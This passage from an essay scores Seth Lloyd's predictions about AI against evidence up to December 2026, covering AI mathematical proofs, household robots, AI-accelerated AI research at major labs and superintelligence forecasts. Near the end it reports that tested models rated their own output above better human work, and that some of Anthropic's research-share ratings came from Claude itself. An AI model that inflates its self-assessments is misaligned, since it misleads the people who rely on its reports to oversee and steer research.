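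*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a paper that looks for reusable ideas in OpenAI's release, supports her reading. It lists the proof's central device as new. The device adds random noise that rarely changes an honestly encoded value but disrupts the complicated patterns a false encoding could contain. A theorem that Khot, Minzer and Safra had already proved then applies unchanged. So the proof combines a new idea with an older human one, as most good mathematics does.

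In at least one other case, the answer itself surprised the experts. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently, given the right yes-or-no lookup function. Aaronson writes that most people in the field expected the answer to be no, but the AI proof shows that it is yes. Lloyd's 2015 complaint that computers could only tell people what their own neural networks already knew is no longer true.

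But people may not gain much insight from an idea they can't follow. Less than a month before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that companies were rushing to announce solutions without isolating the new methods in them. They wrote of "AI-conceived ideas", so they were not denying that AI has ideas. They worried that those ideas might not reach people, and would never come fully alive unless mathematicians developed them.

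Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it, because some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raised another objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He pointed out that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, are already thousands of pages long, too much for any one person to absorb. He wrote that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI proof, as it sometimes does with human ones.

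The Komlós conjecture shows how that can work. The conjecture was that, for any list of vectors of length at most 1, one can choose a plus or minus sign for each vector so that every coordinate of the total stays below a fixed constant, however long the list. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that the first proof, which involved a system called the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent, was quite technical. Much of the technical work was unnecessary for anyone who didn't need the best constant, and the mathematician Bandeira wrote up a simpler version. Karingula and Lovett then found a more elementary proof.

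Other proofs have been harder to understand. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, in 17 million lines of code. Lausson (2026) reports in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages* that a Google employee used Gemini to turn the proof into 43 pages of ordinary mathematics, but at the end of the month no mathematician had yet read through them. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, expects people to write enlightening versions of the new proofs eventually. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow has already got a clearer account of the Unique Games proof from Claude.

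The board game Go has a longer record of people learning from AI. In 2019 Lloyd called a computer's victory over the world champion at Go "an impressive feat" of pattern recognition. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AI overtook them. They also began to play more new moves.

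We score "conceptually shallow" as mixed. The phrase fairly described the digit readers Lloyd had in mind in 2015, but it was wrong about deep learning as a method, which has since produced ideas that specialists have to study to understand.

### Robots, rooms and shoelaces

Lloyd's 2019 chapter shifted his criticism from ideas to physical tasks. He wrote that deep learning's skill with patterns was "far short" of what a robot would need to tidy a room, and that robots "still can't tie their own shoes". Lloyd also reported that when he asked the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio whether computers would soon emulate the human brain, Poggio replied, "Not a chance." He slightly overstated robots' early progress by saying that the best room-cleaning robot in 1997, when a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was a Roomba, which did not go on sale until 2002.

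Five years after the chapter appeared, robots were tying shoelaces, though not on shoes they were wearing. In *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), Tony Zhao and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a pair of robot arms, fixed to a table, to imitate people who had operated them by remote control. They collected more than 26,000 demonstrations across five tasks. The arms tied a bow about 70 percent of the time when the shoe and laces started in a convenient position, and about 40 percent when they didn't. The team trained a separate network for each task, so the one that tied shoes could not be used to hang up a shirt.

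Tidying a room is harder in another way, because every home is laid out differently. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, tested this in 2025 with π0.5, a model that controlled wheeled robots with two arms. The training data included about 400 hours of such robots working in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In homes outside the training data, the robots put dishes in the sink, picked up clothes and straightened bedding. They did about as well as a version trained on data from the test home. However, the company gave credit for partial progress, so a robot could score well without finishing the job. The robots also still made mistakes.

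Later systems have become more dependable at particular chores. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, which also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. This training roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The company ran it for 13 hours making espresso, and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a home it had not seen before. In January 2026 the humanoid robot maker Figure showed one of its robots unloading and reloading a dishwasher for about four minutes without help, but we can't determine from one successful run how often the robot fails.

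Results over a wide range of chores are much weaker. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robots on 50 household tasks in a simulated home, and the winning system scored 26 percent, even with partial credit. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025 and planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

We score Lloyd's claim about robots as mixed. He was right about the robots of 2019, but he blamed the limits of deep learning, and deep learning with more data and larger models has since got robots to tie shoelaces and clear up rooms they had never seen. These results still fall well short of a machine that could reliably keep a stranger's house tidy.

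## Self-improving machines and the date of superintelligence

Building better AI is the skill that matters most for the singularity. In his 2019 chapter, Lloyd discusses the fear that computers will design more and more of their own software and "rapidly bootstrap themselves" to superhuman ability. He answers that machines increasingly learn as people do, from many examples and often with a teacher, human or machine. He thinks this education is as hard and slow for a computer as for a teenager. The resulting skills complement human ones, because computers and people each find patterns that the other misses. He concludes that the evidence points away from a rapid bootstrap.

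His conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Slow learning prevents rapid self-improvement only if the learning takes a long time in calendar terms and each new machine has to be taught from the beginning. The fact that humans and machines have complementary skills prevents it only if designing AI remains something humans do better.

### How fast machines learn

DeepMind had published a counterexample more than a year before the chapter appeared. David Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The program started with the rules of chess and no human games. For each position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure used this output to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After each game against itself,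 the program adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the game's result. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

This is a bootstrap, though only within one game. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of Google's chips. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to match that. Although AlphaZero learned slowly per game, it played so many games that it learned very quickly per day, and only its speed per day matters to how soon machines could overtake people.

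Everything a trained machine has learned can also be copied to another machine, whereas every teenager has to start from scratch. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A 100-gigabit-per-second network link can send it in about 11 seconds, and the copy needs no further training.

Lloyd's comparison is too favorable to computers in one respect. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) puts the language a child meets by the age of 13 at under 100 million words. Chinchilla's training text was roughly ten thousand times as long. This need for data matters wherever examples are scarce or expensive. AlphaZero could play millions of games because the rules of chess make it easy to determine who won, but a laboratory can't train millions of large models to find out which design is best. Lloyd's argument would have been stronger if he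 had said that AI research gives machines few inexpensive examples to learn from.

### Chess teams and complementary skills

Lloyd's example of complementary skills is that the best chess players are humans working with computers. This had been true. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov recalls a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs running three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers, because they were so good at directing their programs. In a similar tournament in 2014, human-computer teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42, according to the writer Kevin Kelly in Wired.

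By 2017 human-computer teams seem to have lost their advantage over programs playing alone. A program won that year's Ultimate Challenge, a tournament open to both, and the best team came third. One tournament with unequal hardware doesn't settle the matter, but correspondence chess points the same way. Its players may consult computers for days over each move, and almost every game in its recent world championship finals has been a draw, so human guidance can add very little. We score the chess claim as failed, because it was probably out of date when Lloyd published it.

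Chess is fairly typical. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI helped by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better at the task, but adding people hurt by 0.54 where the AI was better. A likely reason is that people have to decide when to overrule the AI, and those who are worse at the task will often overrule it wrongly.

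In most of these experiments, people made decisions with AI systems from before mid-2023. In only a few did the person and the AI divide a project between them, which is how researchers use AI agents now. The results still undercut Lloyd's premise, because they suggest that complementarity can end when the machine outperforms the person.

### The exchange with David Chalmers

At the October 2019 meeting, Chalmers argued that once machines reach human level in a wide range of areas, one of those areas will be creating AI. When they get slightly beyond that level, he said, they will build AI slightly better than people can, and therefore better than themselves. Their successors will do the same, "until superintelligence".

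The computer designer Danny Hillis objected that intelligence has many dimensions, and that something could be incredibly smart without being able to make a remotely smart machine. Chalmers replied that correlated abilities would tend to rise together, and that even if they didn't, the ability to create AI would still take off. Lloyd then said that nothing would go off to infinity, because computation is a physical process and there is a limit to how much can be done.

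He had calculated the limit himself in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. At the meeting, Lloyd offered a more modest limit for computers made of ordinary materials, which have about one electronvolt of energy available per operation. One electronvolt allows about 10^15 operations per second. A kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so at one electronvolt per atom it could perform about 5 × 10^40 operations per second.

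Nobody knows how to build, power or cool such a machine, but even the lower limit is about 5 × 10^23 times Lloyd's estimate for the brain. His reply is correct about infinity, but it leaves ample room for a machine to be far cleverer than people.

Wilczek had already given a better reply. He said that things can increase and then saturate, and that some problems may be so hard that progress on them is very slow. In a simple model, doubling the total research done to date on AI software makes the software 2^r times as good, and AI does the research at a speed proportional to its own quality. If r is 1.2, each doubling of total research takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent more time, and progress slows. Chalmers's argument assumes that r is above 1, which was still an open question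 in 2019. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which AI can't increase by thinking faster.

A little later in the same discussion, Lloyd said that neural networks were already helping to design programming systems. Brooks asked, "Programming?", and Lloyd moved on to the difference between a trained network and a written program. Chalmers remembered a program from his childhood called The Last One, which was supposed to write all future programs but did not. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, said that the main problem is specifying what the program is going to do, which was a good guess about the part of the work people would keep longest.

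### AI research done by AI

By 2026 the large laboratories were measuring how much of their research AI did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention finished an estimated 23 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

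These are shares of the work that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

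OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, an earlier flagship model, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

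Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Some of the ratings behind the estimate came from Claude itself.

None of these numbers shows whether AI as a whole is improving faster. To find out, METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is a combined score on many benchmarks, which has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to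 2.8).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

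The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, has tried to calculate how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If each used to supply half the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so output grows with the square root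 of labour. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast, and probably about ten times by now, because the easier ideas have already been found.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But METR measured about one year of acceleration at one company, which is far too little to show that r is above 1, and Cotra calls her estimate of the speed-up very uncertain.

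Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually high score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He may have been talking about newer work than the October report covered, or using the term more loosely. We give the report more weight than the interview because it is based on measurements.

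Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's work, which includes designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The first trial used 11 tasks and six models, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the answer in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet". A second round, published in November as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When people graded the work against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

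The models failed in ways that bear directly on self-improvement. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings and rated their own output above better work by people. If AI judges which AI-made improvements to keep, this bias could send research in the wrong direction without anyone noticing. Epoch is a small organisation and its tasks aren't a fair sample of all research, but they are closer to ordinary research work than problems with known answers are.

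Lloyd predicted that computers would not rapidly bootstrap themselves, because learning would be too slow. We score the prediction as open and his reason as failed. AI now helps build better AI, and at one leading company it has probably sped up progress, but people still choose most of the goals, supply much of the judgment and check the results. The obstacles in 2026 are judgment, reliability and computing power for experiments, rather than slow learning.

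### "Centuries"

Lloyd's estimate was much longer than most AI researchers' at the time. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would, within 45 years, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But the answers clearly depended on the wording. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 50 percent date was 122 years away, which gives Lloyd some support.

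Both predicted dates later moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, put them at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Some forecasts are now much earlier. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal figures and found that AI might do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.

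Todd also checked earlier forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Over 18 months, the public and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected more than most people, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. These forecasts were short-term and covered things like test scores and revenue, so they don't establish when a superintelligence will arrive, but they do show people repeating Wiener's mistake of expecting too little.

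The seven years since 2019 without a superintelligence are very weak evidence in Lloyd's favour. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of a superintelligence arriving is the same every year. If the median wait is m years, the chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m). If "centuries" means a median of 200 years, the chance of arrival by now was 2.4 percent. With a median of 45 years, it was 10.2 percent. The chance of no arrival was therefore 97.6 percent on the long forecast and 89.8 percent on the short one, a ratio of 1.09. Someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely in 2019 should now give the long one a probability of about 52 percent.

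On the same assumptions, it would take about 193 years of nothing happening to favour the longer forecast by ten to one. Lloyd may have meant that such an AI was impossible before 2200, but even then the seven years favour his forecast by only 1.11 to 1. The example also treats the two forecasts as rivals, although the survey asked about AI that can do all human work, while Lloyd was talking about a malign AI able to take over society, which could come much later or never.

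Lloyd's "centuries" and "no singularity" forecasts both remain open under the scoring rule. But the abilities AI has gained since 2019 are much stronger evidence about when superintelligence will arrive than its absence so far. Lloyd's long estimate depended on machines being far from the relevant abilities, and they now do part of the research that would close the gap. In December 2026, a forecast that gives superintelligence almost no chance of arriving in the next two hundred years is very hard to defend, even for someone who thinks Cotra's extrapolation will fail.
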